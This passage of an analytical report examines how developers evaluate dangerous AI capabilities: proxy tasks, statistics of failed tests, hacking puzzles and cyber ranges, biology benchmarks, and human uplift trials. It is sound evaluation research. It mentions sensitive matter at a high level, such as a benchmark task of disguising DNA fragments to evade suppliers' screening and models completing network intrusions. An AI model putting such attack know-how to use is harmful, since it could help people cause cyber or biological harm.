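The developer moves from a harmful ability to a set of puzzles by picking proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues break the side-claim for this step into smaller claims. The tasks have to predict what M could do in a realistic setting, and the threshold has to separate scores at which M would help an attacker from scores at which it wouldn't. Setting that threshold requires knowing how people at each skill level do on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues leave a further claim, that nothing else about the proxy matters, as an assumption without evidence. To support the other claims, a developer can run experiments with people or ask experts how well a given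 attacker would score.

They also list two defeaters at this step. Evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, because the company wants to release it. Skills can also interact, so adding up scores on separate tasks may miss what a model can do when it combines them. For both problems, they propose having outsiders check the choice of tasks or following a shared task standard. A related problem arises earlier in the chain, where governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer doesn't know to test them.

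### What a failed proxy has to imply

Goemans and colleagues consider a proxy adequate if failing it implies that the risk model is of no concern. More exactly, M would very probably pass the proxy if it could cause the harm. Failing the proxy is strong evidence that M lacks the ability only if this condition holds.

A proxy can meet this condition by testing something the harm requires. It can also be easier than the harmful task in every respect that matters, so that any model able to do the harmful task could also do the proxy. The condition has to hold for every serious route to the harm, because an attacker needs only one that works.

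Goemans and colleagues require less than this, defining proxy tasks as ones on which performance correlates with the harmful ability. Scores on hacking puzzles and chess problems probably correlate across models, since newer models do better at both, but failing at chess wouldn't show that a model can't hack.

### Phishing and the missing step

Imagine a model that fails every hacking puzzle but writes excellent phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. An attacker with an employee's password may not need a software flaw to get in. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat an attack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so the chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances of its phases. If any phase has no chance of success, neither does the attack. Getting into the network works differently, because either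 phishing or a software flaw will do:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_flaw)

If phishing works 30% of the time and the model can never find a flaw, the attacker still gets in 30% of the time. The puzzles measure only p_flaw, the model's chance of finding a flaw. A proxy for one step is enough when every route goes through that step, but if there are separate routes, the developer needs a proxy for each one.

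Multiplying the success rates of the phases can also mislead when a person and a model share the work. Suppose an attack has five phases. The data analyst has a 90% chance of success at each of four phases but only a 1% chance at the fifth, so alone she succeeds 0.7% of the time. M has an 80% chance at the fifth phase and can't do any of the others. M would score zero on every test of the whole attack, but together they would succeed 52% of the time.

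Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that gives very different impressions depending on how it is scored. Meta gave four open models ten attempts at each of ten practice machines from the website Hack The Box, and no model fully broke into any of them. But Meta had also divided each break-in into steps, and a model that failed a step received the correct output and moved on to the next. Counting the best attempt on each machine, Meta's own model completed 41% of the steps on average, and the best of the four completed 54%. A score of 0 out of 10 machines is therefore compatible with considerable partial ability, though the step scores don't show that the models would help a real attacker, who might already be able to complete the same steps.

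The template has some protection against this mistake, because its risk model is about helping a person and its set-ups can include human trials, but its wording at the proxy step is looser. Goemans and colleagues say that failure "in either task suite" should rule out the risk model. If that means failing just one of the two suites, the rule would wrongly clear an AI model that can't find flaws but can exploit one that the analyst has found.

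### Bayes' rule

As with any test, a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only to the extent that dangerous models rarely fail it. Suppose that, before the test, model M has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and harmless models fail the proxy 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like M, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless, and 720 of the harmless ones fail.

If dangerous models fail the test 10% of the time, 20 of the 200 fail, along with 720 models that aren't dangerous. The chance that a model which failed is dangerous is then 20/740, or 2.7%. If dangerous models fail 40% of the time, the chance is 80/800, or 10%. M's result is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from M's own scores which failure rate is right.

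Dangerous models can often fail the puzzles even when the puzzles are a good test of hacking. Suppose half of the dangerous models are dangerous because they can hack, and these fail the puzzles only 10% of the time. The other half are dangerous because they can phish, and they fail 90% of the time, as often as harmless models do. Then 100 of the 200 dangerous models fail, and the chance that M is dangerous falls only from 20% to 12%. Puzzles that caught every hacker would lower it only to 11%, so the developer would do better to spend its money on a phishing test.

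As with an expert campaign, the developer could estimate the failure rate from models known to have the ability, but it will have only a few such models. If five were tested and all passed, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of dangerous models fail, even if the five were a random sample. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 models, all passing. In practice, a figure like 10% has to rest mostly on an argument that the harm requires the tested skill, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

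An easier proxy gives stronger evidence when a model fails it, but fewer models fail. Suppose dangerous models fail an easy proxy 1% of the time and harmless ones 20%. A model that fails then has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is lower than either result above. But four out of five harmless models would pass, and passing would not help their developers make a safety case.

Developers have an incentive to choose convenient tasks, which can make a reported failure much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the developer tries five proxies and reports only one that M fails. If dangerous models fail each proxy 40% of the time, independently, a dangerous model has a 92% chance of failing at least one, and a harmless model is almost certain to. The reported failure therefore lowers the chance that M is dangerous only from 20% to about 19%, but a reader who didn't know about the other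 four proxies would calculate 10%. Outside review of the tasks is much more useful if the reviewers also learn which tasks the developer tried and dropped.

### Hacking puzzles

AI developers and government institutes test hacking ability with proxies that range from short puzzles to real software. AISI's puzzles cover areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, and are graded by the skill they require, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

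The best models now do so well on the puzzles that their scores hardly differ. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the collection on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. No developer could base an inability argument for such a model on these puzzles. The puzzles are still useful for a weaker model like M, though they test each skill separately. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) points out that puzzles typically don't require a model to find a way in from outside, establish a foothold, explore the network and spread to other machines.

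### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many of those steps in order. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Anterola and colleagues consider The Last Ones the best public proxy for multi-step hacking ability, but warn that it doesn't directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

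A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. Since April 2026, AISI has built a series of harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, no deliberately planted way in. The main results are:

| Range | Model | Reported | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs |
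| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

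The model failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, but AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part of the range. The failure therefore didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, though a developer could have misread it as evidence that the model can't attack industrial systems. The April runs left the industrial part untested, which is the part that would matter to an attacker already past the office network. Within about a month, a newer version of the same model had completed the range.

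In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution cost $168, so $1,000 would pay for five. OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the higher of its two cyber thresholds, and doesn't argue inability for it in cybersecurity. AISI says the results support that rating.

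Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An inability argument requires testing without safeguards, so the first point matters only for predicting what the public version would do. The other two made the range easier, which weakens the case that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company but would strengthen an inability claim for a model that failed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, though Constantin's account doesn't make clear whether it had the same head start.

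The same reasoning applies to defenders in general. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment that puts AI defenders into a simulated network and compares attackers' success with and without them. Adding defenders makes the test more realistic, but also harder for the attacker. If M failed only when defenders were present, its developer would have to show that real targets are equally well defended, and many aren't. The developer wouldn't need to show this if M also failed without defenders.

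Ranges can also be harder than real attacks, because they give the attacker one target, whereas a criminal can try thousands of organisations and pick the weakest. AISI's earlier ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network, so they can't test phishing or any other way of getting in.

A model's position relative to other models can also change from one kind of test to another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on puzzles. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI says a result like this can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan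 going. This difference matters for an inability claim because a data analyst could keep the plan going herself.

### Real software

Testers can go further and have a model look for unknown flaws in software that people use. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several such flaws, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified them.

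Looking for flaws in real software is the closest test to M's harmful task that doesn't involve attacking an actual organisation, but a failure can be hard to interpret. M may have found nothing because there was no flaw that anyone could have found, whereas a tester who sets a puzzle knows that it contains one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative only because a stronger model later showed that the flaws were there. M's developer could avoid this problem by testing M on old versions of programs whose flaws have since become public, provided that M hadn't read about them in training. Even then, the test would leave out the water company's staff, passwords and habits, which are often what an attacker exploits.

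### Biology: from exam questions to agents

Proxies for biological weapons have developed similarly, except that no one can run the final step. The simplest are sets of multiple-choice questions such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can apply this knowledge, or plan work and correct it.

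Meta's results on the cybersecurity questions suggest that this omission matters. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest of the four models (70.5%) and gpt-oss-120b scored lowest (61.4%). But on the 40 Cybench challenges, gpt-oss-120b solved the most (11) and Llama 4 Maverick the fewest (seven). With only four models and a gap of four challenges, this reversal could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that a model that knows less can also do less. Failure on WMDP would also be weak evidence of inability if the attacker or the model could look up the missing facts.

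The Virology Capabilities Test instead covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong, which are closer to what a struggling novice would need help with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model in the test's original study scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But the test still consists of separate questions, and Chan and colleagues warn that a score doesn't establish the ability to carry out an experiment from start to finish.

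A score of 20% wouldn't by itself show that M can't do virology, because working virologists score hardly any higher. Much of their competence must lie in things the test doesn't measure, so a high score can't be necessary for the work.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do some of the work. It gave eight models software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments so that DNA suppliers' safety checks miss them, and writing a program for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Biologists with programming experience averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on these tasks. Every model that gave usable answers beat the median biologist. On the robot task, model scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.00.

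The comparison probably overstates how well the models perform relative to biologists. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated program, not by writing code, and some of the biologists' errors were programming errors. The benchmark also covers only some of the steps in making a weapon, mostly those done at a computer. It leaves out obtaining materials and most of the manual work, and only trials in which people do that work can show how much a model helps with it.

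Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the disguise task every time. Liu and colleagues rightly left refusals out of the scores, so the test does not show whether these three models could do the task.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, with an older model, o4-mini-high. The model wrote the programs, and a human assistant ran them on a robot and passed back any error messages. All three experiments produced the correct DNA, a higher success rate than the same test had given in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model often didn't check its own work in simulation, whereas the error messages in the laboratory forced it to fix its mistakes. The real laboratory was easier than the simulation in this case because it included a person who told the model what had gone wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that fails in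 simulation would also fail in a laboratory.

### Testing only the easiest routes

A developer can't build a proxy for every route to harm. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help a beginner with a basic attack, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in other risk models. This is a sensible way to save work, and the same inference usually holds for people, since someone who can't add, for example, is unlikely to be good at calculus.

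The objection is that AI models have uneven abilities, so what is easy for people may not be easy for them. AISI finds that models struggle with some cyber tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. Cybench grades its challenges by how fast human competitors solved them, and in Meta's tests three of the four models had a higher success rate on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. Llama 4 Maverick solved one hard challenge and none of the medium ones. A developer who tested it only on medium challenges and inferred that it could not solve hard ones would have been wrong.

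That example shouldn't carry too much weight, because each of the three models solved only one hard challenge, and its published solution might have been in the training data. Difficulty for humans also predicted the models' success fairly well. All four models solved between 43% and 64% of the easy challenges and no more than 13% of the medium or hard ones. So a model that fails the easy challenges will probably fail most of the hard ones, but failing most of them isn't enough when one success on a dangerous task could do serious harm.

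The easiest-route argument is therefore strongest for models that fail easy tasks of many different kinds. GPT-2 fails at basic hacking, persuasion and laboratory planning, so it would be surprising if it could do something harder. If a model solves some expert puzzles but fails some beginners' ones, its failures on easy tasks don't show that it would fail harder ones. M's developer could judge how easy tasks are by which ones earlier models learned first, instead of by how long they take people. The developer should also include easy tasks from other routes, starting with phishing, which none of M's 30 challenges test.

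## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

None of M's tests so far has involved the data analyst. M failed the 30 challenges working alone, but the claim is that she could do little more with M than without it. The direct way to check is to give M to people like her and see how much it helps them.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the risk model and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and ordinary tools such as web search, but only one group also gets the AI model. Random assignment means that other differences between the groups, such as talent, tend to even out as the groups grow. Red-teaming has no control group. If 14% of analysts find a flaw with the AI model, nobody can tell how much it contributed without knowing how many would have found one anyway.

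Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so there is no equivalent of a placebo. Researchers can still hide which group each participant was in from the people who mark the work, and they can fix the measure of success before the trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists some threats that drug trials don't face, such as a company updating its model halfway through. The paper recommends keeping the same model version throughout and monitoring whether participants follow the rules on AI use.

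Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. They define the uplift ratio as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Suppose 10% of analysts succeed without M and 30% succeed with it, which gives a ratio of 3. If M alone never succeeds, the analysts must be contributing something essential. If M alone succeeds 60% of the time, the analysts are making poor use of it, and the trial could underestimate the danger from a more skilful user.

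A model's own score can understate or overstate how much it would help someone. A model that scores zero might still help, and one with an excellent score might be no use to someone who can't recognise a wrong answer or handle the equipment. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, which is not direct evidence that it can help a user work out why an experiment failed.

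Readers need the success rates to interpret the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite even if only one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has enabled someone to cause harm they couldn't have caused before.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

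Most public trials of this kind have tested planning or looking things up, and most of the few that put people in a laboratory were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that gave employees with no laboratory experience either AI or the internet alone.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices from the Boston area worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.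 The models ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, as an inability argument requires. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The other two were a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

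Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks. The results were:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
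| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture came close. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 62%). That comparison is less reliable, because people decided whether to keep coming and AI may have affected that decision.

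Most participants didn't finish the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far they got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Those leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. So AI probably helped people get further, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

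Some people in the internet group might have secretly used AI, which would have hidden a real effect. Four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

### What size of effect the trial leaves open

Novices with AI succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of novices without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI could therefore have cut their success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The interval excludes the fivefold rise that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a concerning effect.

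In percentage points, the same data give an interval from about 10 points worse to about 7 points better. A developer who had decided that a gain of 10 points would be dangerous could say that the trial rules it out. But the trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the rate without AI was so low that doubling it would add only a few points.

The ratio is also fragile because so few participants succeeded. One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other group would have changed it from 0.79 to 1.23. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, says that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

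The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%. It would have missed a rise to about 17% roughly one time in four.

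Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it suggests that the help from mid-2025 models was modest. A developer could reasonably use the trial to argue that those models didn't transform what a novice could do. "No significant difference" would be a poor summary of the trial for that purpose, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that the effect is small or absent.

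### Fourfold gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported a very different result. Novices answered questions and did computer tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

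Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Alternating is efficient because it compares people with themselves, but the results on the written questions still depend on just ten people. The size of the gain is also a little hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold increase on one question set as the most extreme case, so 4.16 is unlikely to be a simple average across the sets.

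Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as experts. AI models working alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that the novices got less from the models than they could have.

Both studies used AI from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Needing manual skill lowers success rates both with and without AI, but on its own it doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 80%, and half of those with a correct plan can carry it out. Success then rises from 10% to 40%,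 which is still a fourfold increase.

Something else must therefore have differed. With eight weeks and unlimited attempts, the internet group had time to find a workable plan by watching videos and learning from mistakes. If 72% of the internet group and 80% of the AI group had a workable plan by the end, and half of those with a plan succeeded, the success rates would be 36% and 40%. The people who got a correct plan only because of AI may also have been the least able to carry it out.

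A fourfold gain was impossible in cell culture because 55% of the internet group succeeded and the maximum is 100%. In cloning, only 18% of the internet group succeeded, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the AI group did no better. This seems to be partly because the AI gave bad advice.

### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on an early part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose which DNA fragments from a set would fit together, and then choose a method for joining them. A good model should have been able to do this for them.

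The original analysis seemed to show that AI had solved the intellectual part of the task and that inexperienced participants had failed at the rest. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the correct fragments. Only 12 people, or 21% of the 56, went on to complete the task.

But many participants had hedged by requesting several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which fragments people used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong ones. Four more had used the right fragments but the wrong method. Among the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%.

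The true rate for the whole group could be lower, because people who chose the wrong fragments might also have been clumsier in the laboratory and failed even with good advice. Manual work was also an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

But if a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so this task would have shown a large benefit from AI. The effect on the main outcome would have been smaller, because it also required participants to grow cells and produce the virus.

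Newer models may already give such advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025 and cope better with badly worded questions. This is evidence about the quality of the advice, but only another trial could show whether novices would follow it successfully.

Hong and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. They may agree with much of it, because they had already reported that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for cloning, and had named poor use of AI as a possible reason for the small effect in their trial.

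The reanalysis doesn't change the finding that mid-2025 models didn't help more novices complete the workflow in that trial, but it makes that finding much weaker evidence about later models. If a lack of manual skill had stopped almost everyone, a developer could have argued that better chatbots would make little difference. But if wrong advice from the chatbots stopped many of the novices, the result could change once developers fix those errors, which they have strong commercial reasons to do.

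Other SecureBio scientists doubt that the need for manual skill was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports their view, because more than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture, which planners had expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, the low success rates in virus production are evidence against it.

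Someone who lacks manual skill might also find a way around that barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), say that if the barrier really is insurmountable, defenders should pay more attention to insiders and to AI agents that misuse commercial laboratories. A trial in which novices do all the work themselves can't measure either risk.

### Amazon's planning trial

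Some parts of the harmful task are too dangerous to practise even with harmless materials, so other trials ask people only to write a plan, which experts then grade. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also recounts an earlier trial, in which Mouton and colleagues at RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without an AI model. The results, published in 2024, showed no significant difference in how workable the plans were. A trial with 15 teams could have missed a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023, so this one is now mainly of historical interest.

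Amazon's researchers began by defining a non-expert. In most of the domains, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but couldn't have completed a degree in the field. The researchers then divided them into three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans without AI | Revises the plan with AI |
| B | Plans without AI | Does not take part |
| C | Plans with AI | Does not take part |

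This design measures two kinds of help separately. Comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B shows whether AI helps people create a plan from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans shows whether AI helps people improve a plan they already have, or revisionist uplift. The distinction matters because a model that is poor at producing plans might still be good at finding mistakes in someone else's.

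Group A's plans could also have improved because people had another day to think about them. A fourth group that revised its plans without AI would have shown how much the extra day helped. Without that group, the comparison probably overstates the model's contribution, which is the safer error for an inability argument.

Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan graded the accuracy and completeness of each part and estimated its chance of success. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In other domains too, experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. A model can give excellent instruction and still add little to what a person could find through a search engine, and testing only the model's answers would not have shown how little it added.

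Under Amazon's criteria, uplift is material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The lack of confirmed uplift in the other three domains therefore isn't evidence of equivalence unless the confidence intervals also exclude a dangerous gain.

Another problem with asking experts how likely a plan is to succeed is that their estimates are rarely checked against real outcomes. In Active Site's trial, one of the few exceptions, forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. Graders who make a similar error on every plan might still rank the plans correctly, but a developer shouldn't read their percentages as the actual risk of an attack.

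### Students, motivation and time

Real attackers differ from trial participants in ways that could make their uplift from AI larger or smaller. The worrying differences for an inability claim are those that make a trial understate attackers' uplift.

Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on participants' earlier experience of biology or AI. But cell culture was the only core task with enough successes for this analysis, and with 153 participants, even a substantial difference between subgroups could have gone unnoticed. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be better at recognising a wrong answer and asking the right question next. One of the people who ran the trial says in a post published by METR (2026) that studies of expert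 teams will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

Participants were also less motivated than someone planning an attack. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. A determined attacker would work harder with or without AI, so the uplift ratio might stay the same while the number of successful attackers rose. In the computer-based study, most people doing the written questions were hourly staff with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to trust that participants didn't cheat. But participants may not have tried hard without AI either, and if they gave up early, the fourfold gain is too high.

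Motivation probably matters more for how people use the AI. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped the model find the fault. An attacker with months to practise could learn to use the model better, or use tools that other people had built on it. However, the participants who used AI most did no better at cell culture than those who used it least. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

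More time could have changed the result in either direction. Participants had 156 hours and couldn't study at home. With more time, the internet group might have caught up, as it had begun to do in cell culture, or the AI group might have completed more tasks, since it had got further with those it left unfinished. A developer can avoid guessing by matching the trial's length to the risk model. M's analyst has several weeks, so a trial of one afternoon would be too short.

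The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, and its cloning task was simpler than in real work. A novice outside the trial would first have to find materials and set up a laboratory. The success rates therefore overestimate what novices could do in the real world. The measured uplift may not be too high, however, because AI might help more with those missing stages than with the ones the trial included.

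### Results for models that are already out of date

According to a METR post, companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. Most of the models used in the trial were available from the start, but participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August, shortly before the trial ended. The trial therefore measured a changing set of models. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

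A finding that AI doesn't help can quickly become outdated, because the next model may be better, while a finding that it does help will usually still hold. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. They estimated that by September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that had disappeared were failures that newer models no longer make. They did not measure how quickly the results of uplift trials become outdated, but a chatbot that gives novices the wrong DNA fragments in such a trial is also making a mistake that newer models may not make.

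The "internet only" comparison group is also becoming outdated, because it is increasingly unlike people outside a trial. Active Site, for example, had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show. If developers let the comparison group use ordinary search with AI built in, the measured uplift from a new model would shrink, even if that model were more dangerous than any before it.

Repeating the trial for every release would be slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. But most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. A trial can also compare two models directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this by randomly assigning people an older or a newer model for the same piece of research.

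Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift instead. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then apply that relationship to a new model's scores. This would be quick, but there are few past trials, and benchmark scores can predict uplift poorly. For example, in early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own fields, but novices who had access to it in a trial that summer gained little or nothing on the main outcome.

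The post on METR's site proposes a compromise in which researchers run large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, and developers use the benchmarks for each release in between. Its author accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a trial with worrying results. A company that sells access to M through its own servers could do that within days, but it would be too late if the company had already published M's weights.

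## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid after release

Suppose a trial finds that data analysts do a little better with M than without it, but still not as well as cybersecurity apprentices. M is then below its developer's capability threshold. But if people can do serious harm with less skill than an apprentice has, the threshold is too high, and M could be dangerous anyway.

A developer has to show both that its model's capabilities fall below the threshold and that the threshold is set at the right level. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of the three leading companies and found that the companies set them ad hoc and gave little justification.

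### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's wording below comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). The company was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), the version that Anterola and colleagues examined in July 2026. In paraphrase, a model crosses a threshold if it does the following:

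| Company | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. Novel weapons: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory engineering itself |
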